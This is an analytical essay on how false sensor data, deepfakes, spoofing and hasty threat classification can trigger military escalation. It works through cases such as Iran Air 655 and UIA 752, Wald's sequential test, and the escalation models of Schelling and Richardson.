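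The closest call involved the British destroyer *Defender*. On 18 and 19 June 2021, false AIS data showed it sailing to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, while a live webcam showed it docked in Odesa. Four days later it did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russia said its forces fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path. The earlier fake does not explain the confrontation, because Russia was responding to a real ship. But *Defender* was broadcasting its position over AIS at the time, and Global Fishing Watch thinks it was probably doing so to show that it was only passing through. Someone had faked its movements on that same system days earlier, but the broadcast still helped because people could check it against other evidence.

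### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India launched missile strikes on Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries exchanged drones, missiles and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May. On the first night, an AI-made deepfake video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets. The video reached prime-time television debates before fact-checkers exposed it, according to The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict*. Indian channels also announced a coup in Pakistan and the capture of Islamabad, neither of which had happened. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) describes an AI-made image of a ruined stadium in Rawalpindi that drew 9.6 million views. Only 73 of the 437 misleading X posts it examined carried a correcting note.

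Khan and colleagues write that this material fed the escalation, but they studied only posts, which cannot show why a commander ordered a strike. McClafferty's interviews with 30 experts and former diplomats and officers from the two countries provide more direct evidence about decisions. She concluded that the escalation was mainly deliberate. Disinformation could have accelerated inadvertent escalation, but she found that none occurred. Most of her interviewees were not the people giving the orders, so they may have missed disinformation's influence on a particular decision, though no such case has come to light.

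The fakes used up attention. India's chief of defence staff, Anil Chauhan, said that countering false narratives took 15% of the armed forces' effort, as Deccan Chronicle's *Fake Narratives Consumed 15% of Army's Time During Operation Sindoor* reports. Governments' procedures for authenticating material also could not keep up with its spread online, according to Neog's *A Live-Streamed Crisis*.

Pakistan's military spokesmen repeatedly denied the drone raids on India of 7 and 8 May, and this conventional denial came closer than any other deception to driving the escalation. India struck Pakistani air-defence sites on the morning of 8 May and called this a proportionate reply. The Stimson Center study points out that people in Pakistan who believed the denial saw an unprovoked new attack, and that some members of the Pakistani elite complained in private that their government should already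 have hit back. Pakistan's generals presumably knew whether they had sent the drones, so the denial is unlikely to have misled them about India's reasons. It could still have narrowed their choices, because a public that believes its country has been attacked twice and has not replied will demand a reply.

### The 2026 war with Iran

Satellite-navigation spoofing broadcasts counterfeit signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* reports that, by Windward's count, interference affected more than 1,100 ships in the Gulf region within 24 hours early in the war. Screens showed supertankers circling over dry land. In Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, the engineer Todd Humphreys said he was "quite certain" Iran was responsible.

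When a satellite receiver falsely places a ship on an airport runway, an experienced crew notices the error and steers by eye and radar. But the ship's AIS transmitter, working as designed, takes its position from the same receiver and broadcasts it to everyone nearby, so each captain sees hundreds of ships where they are not. Other errors were more plausible. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 10 March, interference made ships appear to sail in straight lines toward the strait, on courses they were not following.

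Spoofing made the strait harder to navigate, but Bloomberg Government's *GPS Jamming Floods Strait of Hormuz, Adding to the Fog of War* (2026) attributes the collapse in shipping mainly to missiles and drones. There is no public case from this war of a commander firing or holding fire because of a ship's false position. Militaries do use spoofing to affect weapons directly, as Israel did widely in 2024 to defend itself against missiles from Iran and Hezbollah.

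Fabricated pictures of the war reached millions of people. Channels Television describes an AI-made satellite image, posted by an Iranian news outlet, that showed a devastated American base in Qatar. After Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have attacked the aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln*, AI-made images of the ship followed, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. These fakes were better suited to persuading the public that Iran was winning than to deceiving American commanders, who could ask the base or the ship. The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo, which did set American forces planning an operation that spring, reportedly came from an American analyst's use of a chatbot, and nobody has publicly blamed an enemy for it.

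Treating every suspicious picture as false would not have been safe either. An analyst at the defence intelligence company Janes told The National that an AI mock-up of damage to an American naval base in Bahrain turned out to show "pretty much exactly what happened" (*Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs*, 2026). EDMO's *The First AI War* found that, during another round of fighting between Israel and Iran, people dismissed authentic photographs as fakes, including one of a body in the rubble in Tehran.

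### Could a third party start a war?

During the Cold War, strategists worried that a small nuclear power might deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, a scenario they called catalytic war. James Johnson argues in Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* that AI and cyber tools make this more plausible, because a third party without nuclear weapons could now start such a war just by planting false information where nuclear-armed rivals will find and believe it.

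In one of Johnson's scenarios, during a tense period, a third party floods social media and open mapping sites with false evidence that state A is moving its mobile nuclear missiles. State B cannot verify the evidence, but under pressure from its military to respond, it strikes first. In another, hackers feed one country's AI-assisted intelligence system a deepfake of its rival's commanders plotting an attack. A more ambitious deceiver could attack both sides at once and convince each that the other was responsible. Johnson thinks that leaders in a crisis would be inclined to believe the worst, that the source of the deception would be hard to trace, and that a launch-on-warning posture would leave little time to trace it.

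His best real example is from 2016, when a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded with a veiled nuclear threat on Twitter, reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then called the report fictitious. The fabrication involved no sophisticated technology, and no forces are known to have moved in response. Where machines react automatically, a false report can have effects sooner, as a false news post did in the stock market in 2013.

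Johnson's scenarios require several failures in a row. The fake has to get past analysts, other sensors have to give no data or misleading data, and leaders have to choose an enormous risk over a few more hours of checking. He acknowledges that countermeasures might expose the fake, or that the accused state might reassure its rival through private channels, though the possibility of deception makes such reassurance less convincing. The 2025 crisis is some evidence against him, since fakes spread widely while two nuclear powers were at war and none is known to have caused a strike. But it also supports part of his case, because it began when a small group of gunmen killed tourists and India held Pakistan responsible while publishing little evidence. The two governments dispute whether Pakistan was behind the attack. A third party that wants a war between them may do better with a real atrocity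 than with a fake video.

### Could deception prevent one?

Edward Geist reaches a more hopeful conclusion in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. Many strategists fear that AI will combine data from enough sensors for a country to find all of an enemy's missile launchers and submarines and destroy them in a single strike. Geist thinks deception will prevent this. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his idea that AI may act as a "fog of war machine", which helps the side that is hiding more than the side that is searching.

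Lin (2025) argues in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, that some of the attacker's data will be false, and that deciding what to ignore requires a theory that the data cannot supply. The attacker must also reconcile each new source with all the others, and in the worst case the computation grows faster than any computer can keep up with. Lin adds that the defender knows its own forces better than the attacker does and can test decoys against a simulated attack, while the attacker has to plan without knowing which decoys it will face.

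Decoys can sharply reduce an attacker's chance of locating every launcher before a disarming strike. Suppose an enemy has 50 mobile launchers, and the attacker is 99% sure of the location of each, independently of the others. The chance that it has located all of them is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If good decoys reduce its confidence to 90% for each launcher, the chance falls to 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Lin notes that the worst case in computer science may not arise in practice, and that an approximate answer is often much easier to compute. But an approximate answer is of little use here, because an attacker that finds 95% of the launchers still leaves two or three to fire back.

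Johnson and Geist are largely describing different decisions. Geist's attacker is considering a strike while under no immediate threat and needs to be nearly certain that it will work, so doubt discourages it from striking. Johnson's leaders think they are about to be attacked, and doubt may push them to act before they lose the chance. The effect of doubt probably depends on whether leaders expect their weapons to survive an attack. If they do, they can wait to see whether a doubtful warning is real. Horowitz (2026) similarly argues that states more confident in their ability to retaliate seem less likely to adopt AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. By this reasoning, decoys that protect a country's missiles make a crisis safer, while false data in its warning system make it more dangerous.

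Decoys meant to protect a country's launchers can also make it look more prepared for war than it is. A country that fears a strike may send dummy launchers out of their shelters along with the real ones, so that an attacker cannot tell which to hit. If an opponent's software counts dispersed launchers as preparation for war, it will count the dummies too.

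## Why threats are classified too soon

Anyone watching for an attack must repeatedly choose between classifying an event now and waiting for more evidence. A classification is premature if someone settles on it before gathering or checking evidence that was still obtainable. Both premature and careful classifications can turn out to be right or wrong.

### How much evidence is enough

During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald devised a rule for this kind of choice, at first so that the American military could inspect munitions without testing more of them than it needed to. His sequential test compares two hypotheses, here that an event is an attack and that it is harmless. Each observation *x* has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable it is in an attack than in a harmless event:

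P(x | attack) / P(x | harmless)

Multiplying the ratios of independent observations gives a running total, L. The observer keeps watching while L lies between a lower limit B and an upper limit A, declares an attack if L reaches A, and declares the event harmless if L falls to B. For a false-alarm rate α and a missed-attack rate β, Wald showed that the limits should be about:

A = (1 − β) / α and B = β / (1 − α)

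Suppose a suspicious sign appears on 75% of radar sweeps if an aircraft is attacking and on 25% if it is harmless. Each sweep with the sign multiplies L by 3, and each sweep without it divides L by 3. With limits of 81 and 1/81, the test takes 7.8 sweeps on average and gives the wrong answer 1.2% of the time. With narrower limits of 9 and 1/9, it takes 3.2 sweeps on average but is wrong 10% of the time. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

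Wald's test has no deadline, but a missile can arrive before the evidence reaches a limit. With a deadline, the best limits move closer together as time runs out and meet at the last moment. The observer then has to decide how probable an attack must be to justify acting on it.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability of an attack. Treating the event as an attack has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Treating it as harmless has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a missed attack. Acting is better when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

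p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If leaders judge a miss to be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, that the threat is real. Leaders who act at exactly that threshold will be wrong about the threat nine times in ten, even though each decision is correct given how they weigh the two errors.

The strength of evidence needed to reach the threshold depends on the prior, the probability of attack before the new evidence arrives. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. A threshold of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. From a prior of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 99/9 = 11. If a crisis raises the prior to 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, a ratio of 19/9, about 2, is enough. Evidence that was too weak to justify firing a week earlier can then be sufficient,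 even if the sensors work exactly as before.

A commander may also underestimate C_false by leaving out the opponent's reaction. If including that reaction triples C_false, the threshold rises to 3 / (3 + 9), or 25%. With a prior of 5%, the evidence then needs a likelihood ratio of about 6 instead of 2.

### What pushes the decision earlier

A short warning leaves less time to classify a threat. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish time pressure inherent in a situation, such as a nuclear missile's flight of less than 30 minutes, from pressure that an organisation creates. They argue that faster software may not relieve the first kind. People would still have to check its warnings, because one rare mistake could start a nuclear war, and the checking could use up the time saved. Whether it does depends on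 what the software provides, since an officer can check a radar track faster than an unexplained classification.

An organisation can pressure its own staff to classify targets quickly. In press reports about Israeli software that generated lists of bombing targets in Gaza, anonymous sources said that superiors judged reviewers by how many targets they produced, and one described spending about 20 seconds on each. If these accounts are accurate, the reviewers' own command created the time pressure.

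Fear of losing weapons or commanders raises C_miss, because missing an attack does more harm if the attack destroys the means of retaliating. This is the reasoning behind launch on warning. Leaders who expect to be killed or cut off may also give junior officers authority to fire, although those officers usually know less about what else is happening.

Earlier alarms make people more likely to expect a threat, and a past disaster can also change the rules for when to fire. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly attacked the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes how the United States then revised its rules of engagement to stress that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

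Rules that fix a response in advance save time, and people can write them calmly. But the rules may have people judge something easier than whether an aircraft is attacking, such as whether it has turned away after a warning. An airliner whose crew never heard the warning will fail that test.

### Why a label persists

An operator who calls out "F-14" passes on a conclusion without saying how strong the evidence is, so the next person cannot tell whether the operator was 55% or 99% sure. If several people repeat the label, listeners may also mistake the repetition for additional evidence. Suppose the prior probability of attack is 5% and one ambiguous signal has a likelihood ratio of 3. The signal raises the probability to about 14%. A commander who hears about that signal from three people and treats their reports as independent will multiply the prior odds by 27 and arrive at about 59%.

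A threat label affects how people interpret later events. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which later estimates stay too close to the first one. Amoroso and colleagues expect the same effect when a machine makes the first judgement. Withdrawing a label also takes more effort than repeating it, because somebody has to notice the contrary evidence and interrupt busy people with it.

### Iran Air 655

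On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and all 290 people aboard died. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Department of Defense inquiry, could compare the crew's memories with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system, but the recordings did not show what the captain and his closest advisers had called up on their own consoles.

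| Time | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | An aircraft 47 miles away, with a transponder code of a type that civil and military aircraft both use | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, climbing | Several operators follow it on their consoles |
| 10:19 | About 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first warning, on a military frequency |
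| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code | The identification supervisor reports a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and a colleague adds the label "F-14" to the large screen |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells the task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raises a hand in acknowledgement |
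| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, still climbing | The captain holds fire. Some operators later recall a descent starting around now |
| 10:23 | 16 to 14 miles, 11,230 to 12,000 feet | An operator reports falling altitude, and the captain decides to fire |
| 10:24 | 12,950 feet at launch and 13,500 feet at impact, 8 miles away | Several of the crew later recall an aircraft descending through 7,000 to 8,000 feet |

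The F-14 report probably began with a real signal from a different aircraft. The supervisor had selected the airliner on his screen, but he had to manually move the zone from which his equipment accepted identification signals. The zone stayed over Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield, for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the signal. Fogarty could not establish which aircraft sent it.

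Nobody found an equipment fault that would explain the reported descent. Fogarty suggested that an operator might have confused altitude with range, which really was falling. A navy medical team proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. The large screen could not show altitude, so anyone checking it had to use a smaller display. The captain's air-warfare adviser had that display in front of him but relied on his colleagues' reports.

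The crew also had a misleading sense of what was normal. In the month before, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners. But ships challenge aircraft that already look suspicious, so these counts missed most airline traffic. At least 1,775 airline flights crossed the area in a single week that July. Even a military aircraft was not necessarily attacking, and the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been in February.

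Much of the case against the airliner was that it did not respond to warnings. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, found that seven challenges went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. UPI (1988) reported that four more went out on a civil frequency that its crew were supposed to monitor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Warning to Iran Jet Came Seconds Before Attack, Report Says*, only one warning identified Flight 655, and it came from another ship, the frigate *Sides*, about 40 seconds before the attack. Fogarty thought that the pilot was probably too busy with the climb to be listening. The captain of the attacking ship also had fire-control radar directed at the aircraft, which a fighter pilot might have noticed but an airliner normally has no equipment to detect. An attacker would probably not have responded to any of this, but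 neither would many airliners, so silence was only weak evidence of an attack, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

The officers on *Sides* had heard the F-14 label too. Their captain saw the aircraft climbing and judged it no threat, partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. His decision was easier, since the aircraft was not flying towards him and he was not fighting gunboats. Still, he reached the right answer in the time available, with the same label and similar data.

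The mistaken label persisted after the aircraft was shot down. *Vincennes* reported shooting down an F-14 at 10:49, and more than nine hours later a written report from the ship still described a descending fighter at 7,800 feet. The recordings showed that the airliner had passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it, while falling towards the sea. By the time of that report, Washington knew that the aircraft was probably an airliner, but President Reagan's statement that day, published by the Reagan Library (1988), already called the shooting "a proper defensive action".

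Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought that the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. Crowe also thought that the captain would have fired even without the F-14 label, because the aircraft would still have been "assumed hostile". If he was right, the label that mattered most was "assumed hostile", which an operator applied in the first minute, before anyone had much evidence.

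All three officers supported the captain's decision, given what others had told him. Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it. Iran told the International Court of Justice that the aircraft had been in Iranian airspace. The ship's warnings had placed it in international waters, but Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that it had been in Iranian waters. The civil investigation also criticised the ship's lack of information. It found that *Vincennes* could not hear the airliner talk to air traffic control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*.

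### Ukraine International Airlines 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that American troops were using, in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Expecting a counterattack, Iran put its air defences on their highest alert and placed mobile missile launchers near Tehran's international airport, but left the airspace open. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guards later said that the air-defence network had warned of incoming cruise missiles several times that night, though no American strike came.

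Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off for Kyiv at 6:12 a.m. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) reconstructs what followed, mostly from times that Iran supplied:

- **6:13:56:** The operator of a Russian-made Tor-M1 launcher begins analysing the aircraft and classifies it as a threat.
- **6:14:19:** The operator tries to report it to a coordination centre, according to Iran, but the message does not get through.
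- **6:14:39:** The operator fires without an answer.
- **6:15:09:** The operator fires a second missile.
- **6:18:23:** The aircraft crashes, killing all 176 people aboard.

Hajizadeh said the operator had ten seconds to decide. By Iran's own timeline, the first missile came 43 seconds after the analysis began and 20 seconds after the failed message.

Far less is known about what this operator saw than about the displays on *Vincennes*. Iran's final report says that the launcher's direction system was 105 degrees out of line, while an earlier Iranian report gave 107 degrees (Binnie, 2020). An airliner climbing away from the airport, to the southeast, would therefore have appeared to come from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. Given this false direction, the operator inferred that the target was a cruise missile.

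The misalignment should not have affected the aircraft's apparent speed or vertical movement, so the operator might have noticed that the supposed missile was climbing. But the Canadian team did not know how precisely this launcher showed altitude. The team also could not establish whether the launcher had working equipment to identify friendly aircraft, or whether that equipment could communicate with a civilian transponder. The operator had other reasons to expect an attack, including warnings earlier that night and the knowledge that attackers usually strike air-defence batteries first.

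The Hill's *Iran blames air defense operator’s error for downing of Ukraine jet* reports that Iran's final report attributed the loss to the operator's mistake, and that a Ukrainian official criticised the report. The Canadian team found no evidence of a planned attack or of an order to fire. It accepted that the operator had probably misidentified the aircraft, but disputed that the mistake was one person's. The Government of Canada argued that the operator's superiors should have noticed the misalignment while the launcher was tracking the nine other flights that had left the airport that morning.

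Iran says that the fault arose when the crew moved the launcher 100 metres at 4:54, and that the launcher then stood by until 6:07. The Canadians found this hard to believe of a unit on the highest alert. They could not confirm that the operator had tried to call the centre. If communications did fail, they thought an overloaded network was a more likely cause than jamming. Canada is not a disinterested party, because it lost 55 citizens, and its account is incomplete, because it had no access to the launcher's recorders. But Iran left its military's wider conduct out of its investigation, and only Iran can settle most of these points.

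### When an early decision is reasonable

In close air defence, waiting can also get people killed. The *Vincennes* crew knew what had happened to *Stark*. Iranian aircraft carried missiles with a range of up to 13 miles, and the approaching aircraft was covering more than 6 miles a minute. The captain had said he would fire at 20 miles, but he had already let it come closer. Had he waited another minute, it would have been within about 4 miles.

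The right threshold also depends on what the aircraft might be if it is harmless. Suppose we count only lives, and assume that a missed attack would kill 37 people, as on *Stark*. If the harmless aircraft would be an airliner with 290 people aboard, the threshold is 290 / (290 + 37), or about 89%. If it would be a fighter on patrol with a crew of two, the threshold is 2 / (2 + 37), or about 5%. No captain would count exactly like this, since his first duty was to defend his ship and a hit might have sunk it. But the calculation shows that the F-14 label, besides making an attack seem more likely, also made firing by mistake seem less harmful.

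The captain had less than a minute to make the final decision and no time to investigate, but his adviser had time to glance at the altitude on the console in front of him. Crist defended the decision to fire but censured the adviser for not making sure that what he told the captain was accurate. By that standard, the classification was premature even with so little time.

The best opportunity to check the display's direction probably came before Flight 752 took off. Four other airliners left Tehran between 5:00 and 5:39. If the launcher's radar was on, comparing any one of them with the airport's departures would have shown that the display was off by more than a quarter turn.

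## How the three parts reinforce one another

Machine error, deception and premature classification can each produce a false alarm on one side. The alarm may go no further, and neither the 1988 nor the 2020 shootdown is known to have set off a chain of alerts between two militaries. An error spreads only if someone reacts to it visibly and the opponent misreads the reaction. Several writers have modelled this process since the 1930s. The mathematical models each have a tipping point, which depends on how strongly the two sides react to each other, not on how serious the first error was.

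### The burglar downstairs

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for RAND, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two sides' fears of being attacked could feed on each other until a small chance of attack became a large one. He introduced the problem with the example of a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fear that the other is about to shoot in self-defence, and may realise that the other has the same fear.

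His first answer was that they could not, if both sides calculated correctly and knew the same facts. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, which reprints the paper, Schelling (1980) gives each outcome a value. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If that chance is 20% for both, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back, and thinking about each other's fears does not add to the danger. If the chance is 80%, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. War becomes certain once the chance passes 50%, because both sides then do better by attacking.

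In Schelling's model, the danger builds gradually when leaders can adjust a warning system instead of simply choosing war or peace. Leaders who fear an attack more will accept weaker evidence of one, which makes them more likely to "retaliate" against a false alarm. This puts the opponent in greater danger, so it adjusts its own system in the same way, and the chance of a mistaken attack rises on both sides.

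Whether this process settles down depends on two slopes: how much A's chance of a mistaken attack rises for each percentage point added to B's, and how much B's rises for each point added to A's. Schelling showed that a stable balance requires the product of the slopes to be below 1. As an invented example, suppose a shock adds one point to A's chance. If both slopes are 0.5, A's chance rises by a total of 1 / (1 − 0.25), or about 1.3 points. If both are 0.9, it rises by 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.3 points. If the product reaches 1, the rise never levels off.

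Each side's setting makes sense given the other's, yet both would be safer if both systems were less sensitive. If the two sides were equally unlikely to attack on purpose and had to have identical systems, they would prefer to have no warning systems. But an agreement to reduce sensitivity is hard to enforce, because sensitivity depends largely on how long people will wait to be sure, which an inspector cannot see.

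When one side goes on alert, the other does not always become more likely to attack. An opponent on alert is harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake would do the attacker more harm. Schelling noted that this can outweigh the added fear and make a side more cautious. He wrote in 1960 that wars are caused by decisions rather than accidents, so a government has to constrain its decisions as well as prevent accidents.

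### Alerts that are hard to reverse

Schelling later turned from probabilities to physical preparations for war. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reproduces long passages on this from his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, where he calls the problem "the dynamics of mutual alarm". He wrote that in 1914 a country preparing for war took the same steps as one starting a war, so an enemy could not tell which it was doing.

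Some preparations also leave a force worse off if no attack follows. Bombers that take off on a warning and then return have tired crews and need fuel, and they are easier to destroy on the ground than before they left. A missile whose fuel cannot stay in its tanks has a similar problem. Leaders who have ordered such a step know their forces will soon be less ready, which gives them a reason to attack while readiness is at its peak.

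Forces that can survive an attack reduce the pressure to act quickly, because their owners can wait and an opponent who knows this has less reason to hurry too. Leaders can also hold back on purpose. Schelling thought the Soviet Union might have avoided drastic alerts during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis so as not to make matters worse.

### Two warning systems joined together

Schelling's models mostly treat each side as a single decision-maker. Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, looked instead at the organisations that ran nuclear forces. In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, he argued that warning systems and weapons had become tightly coupled, so a disturbance in one part quickly affects the rest. An ordinary army can lose a unit and fight on, but a nuclear force cannot ignore even one enemy submarine, which might destroy much of the bomber force or kill the national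 leadership. Nuclear forces therefore depend on immediate warning and prearranged responses.

The United States and the Soviet Union also used sensors to watch each other's forces and even warning systems. Bracken concluded that in some respects the two sides had become one enormous system, in which a precaution by either could raise the alert level of both. He compared these alerts to ratchets, which turn easily in only one direction.

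His example from April 1978 shows two sides reacting to each other, though it ended well. Two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast. From there they could have hit bomber bases and Washington with very little warning. The United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and eventually dispersed the aircraft, partly to show Moscow that it had noticed. In a crisis, dispersing bombers might have looked like preparation for an attack. Soviet sensors apparently detected the move almost at once, and the submarines soon went back to their usual positions. The American reaction led the Soviet side to back away, so the exchange did not work like a ratchet, which moves in only one direction.

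Bracken agreed that a single error was very unlikely to start a war in peacetime, because many checks stood in the way. He worried about several errors happening at once during a crisis. Putting forces on alert removes some of the checks and creates more activity for the other side to misread.

On the night of 5 November 1956, while British and French forces were attacking Egypt and Soviet troops were crushing the Hungarian uprising, American commanders received reports at about the same time of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical failure, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise. Each report was weak evidence, but together they looked like one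 Soviet operation. General Andrew Goodpaster, at the White House, reportedly feared that they might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes.

Both Schelling and Bracken relied heavily on 1914 as the case in which alerts dragged governments into war. The historian Francis Gavin thinks Schelling and his colleagues misread it. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), he writes that most historians now see the First World War as the result of deliberate political choices, and that the evidence for accidental war and inadvertent escalation is thin. A loop is still possible because mutual alerts could worsen a crisis that began for political reasons. But without 1914, there is no agreed example of alerts causing a war between great powers. The 1956 and 1978 cases show how such a process might begin, but it stopped in both.

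### When the sensors themselves are targets

Once fighting has started, one side may deliberately destroy equipment that the other uses to watch for nuclear attack. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the mixing of nuclear and conventional systems "entanglement". In *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, Acton (2018) points out that the United States uses the same satellites to detect a nuclear attack and to guide defences against conventional missiles. Russia has dual-use equipment too, such as early-warning radars that also track objects in space (Acton, 2018). The United States might attack these radars in a conventional war just to protect its satellites.

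Acton describes three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear escalation:

- **Misinterpreted warning:** Russia attacks American early-warning systems so that its conventional missiles can get past the defences in Europe. Washington thinks that Russia is clearing the way for a limited nuclear strike.
- **The damage-limitation window:** The United States plans to limit the harm from a nuclear war partly by finding and destroying enemy missiles. If it is losing the sensors it needs for this, leaders may feel that they must act before the chance disappears.
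- **Crisis instability:** American strikes on Chinese or Russian sensors look like the start of an attempt to disarm the country. It moves its mobile missiles to protect them, and Washington sees the movement as aggressive.

The last of these is an escalation loop that involves no sensor error. The strikes and missile movements are real, and both sides misjudge only their purpose. The loop also weakens the warning system just when leaders most need it, because a country that has lost a radar has less evidence for dismissing the next alarm. Acton thinks threats or further conventional strikes would be a more likely response than nuclear use.

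The war with Iran showed that early-warning radars can become targets very quickly. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* (2026) reports that an Iranian attack on the first day damaged a large American-made radar in Qatar, hitting at least one of its three faces. Photographs that The Aviationist (2026) described in April suggested the damage was worse than satellite images had shown. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so Washington had little reason to see the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. Russia also did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukraine, which has none either, damaged one of its early-warning radars with drones in 2024. Avoiding a nuclear response would be much harder if one nuclear power attacked another's warning system.

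In *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa reject the argument more broadly. They say that countries have often used dual-capable systems without causing nuclear escalation, and that it is bad logic to think leaders must "use it or lose it". Their evidence is a good reason to doubt that confusion automatically leads to nuclear war, but it is less reassuring about a war between nuclear powers whose sensors are failing, because there has been almost no experience of one.

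### Richardson's two equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, had written down a general theory of mutual hostility before nuclear weapons existed. Let *x* be country A's hostility towards B, and *y* be B's hostility towards A. Richardson usually measured hostility by military spending, but in a crisis one could use the level of alert. The rates at which the two change are:

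dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The terms have these meanings:

- **ky and lx** are the reactions. A becomes more hostile in proportion to B's hostility, with strength *k*, and B reacts to A with strength *l*.
- **−ax and −by** are the restraints. The more hostile a country already is, the more cost, exhaustion and opposition at home hold it back.
- ***g* and *h*** are grievances, which push hostility up even if the other side is doing nothing. A negative value represents goodwill.

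To find the tipping point, hold B's hostility fixed. A's hostility then settles where the reaction and the grievance balance the restraint, at x = (k/a)y + g/a. One extra unit of hostility from B therefore eventually adds k/a units to A's. In the same way, one extra unit from A adds l/b units to B's. A unit that goes all the way round comes back as:

(k/a) × (l/b) = kl / ab

If *kl* is smaller than *ab*, the extra hostility shrinks on each round trip and both sides settle at a steady level, which for A is (bg + kh) / (ab − kl). If *kl* is greater than *ab*, the extra hostility grows on each round trip, and if both sides have grievances, hostility increases without limit. This is the same kind of condition as Schelling's, with k/a and l/b as the two slopes.

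As an invented example, suppose the restraints and grievances all equal 1. If *k* and *l* are both 0.5, each side's hostility settles at 2. If both are 0.9, it settles at 10. If both are 1.1, it never settles. A modest change in how strongly people react can therefore have a much larger effect near the tipping point than far from it.

If both sides' reactions and restraints all became a thousand times faster, *kl* and *ab* would grow by the same factor, so a stable pair would remain stable and an unstable pair would escalate a thousand times faster. But automation is quite likely to speed up only the reactions, since software can issue an alert in seconds, while exhaustion and political opposition take days or years. That would increase *kl* but not *ab*, which could make a stable pair unstable.

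Richardson fitted his theory to the military budgets of the two European alliances between 1909 and 1913 and found a growth rate of about 0.7 a year, fast enough for spending above a baseline to double in roughly a year. The fit is close, but it uses only four yearly changes. Gavin notes that many scholars see arms races as a result of political disputes, not as a cause of war in themselves. Britain and France had an intense naval race in the mid-nineteenth century without fighting each other.

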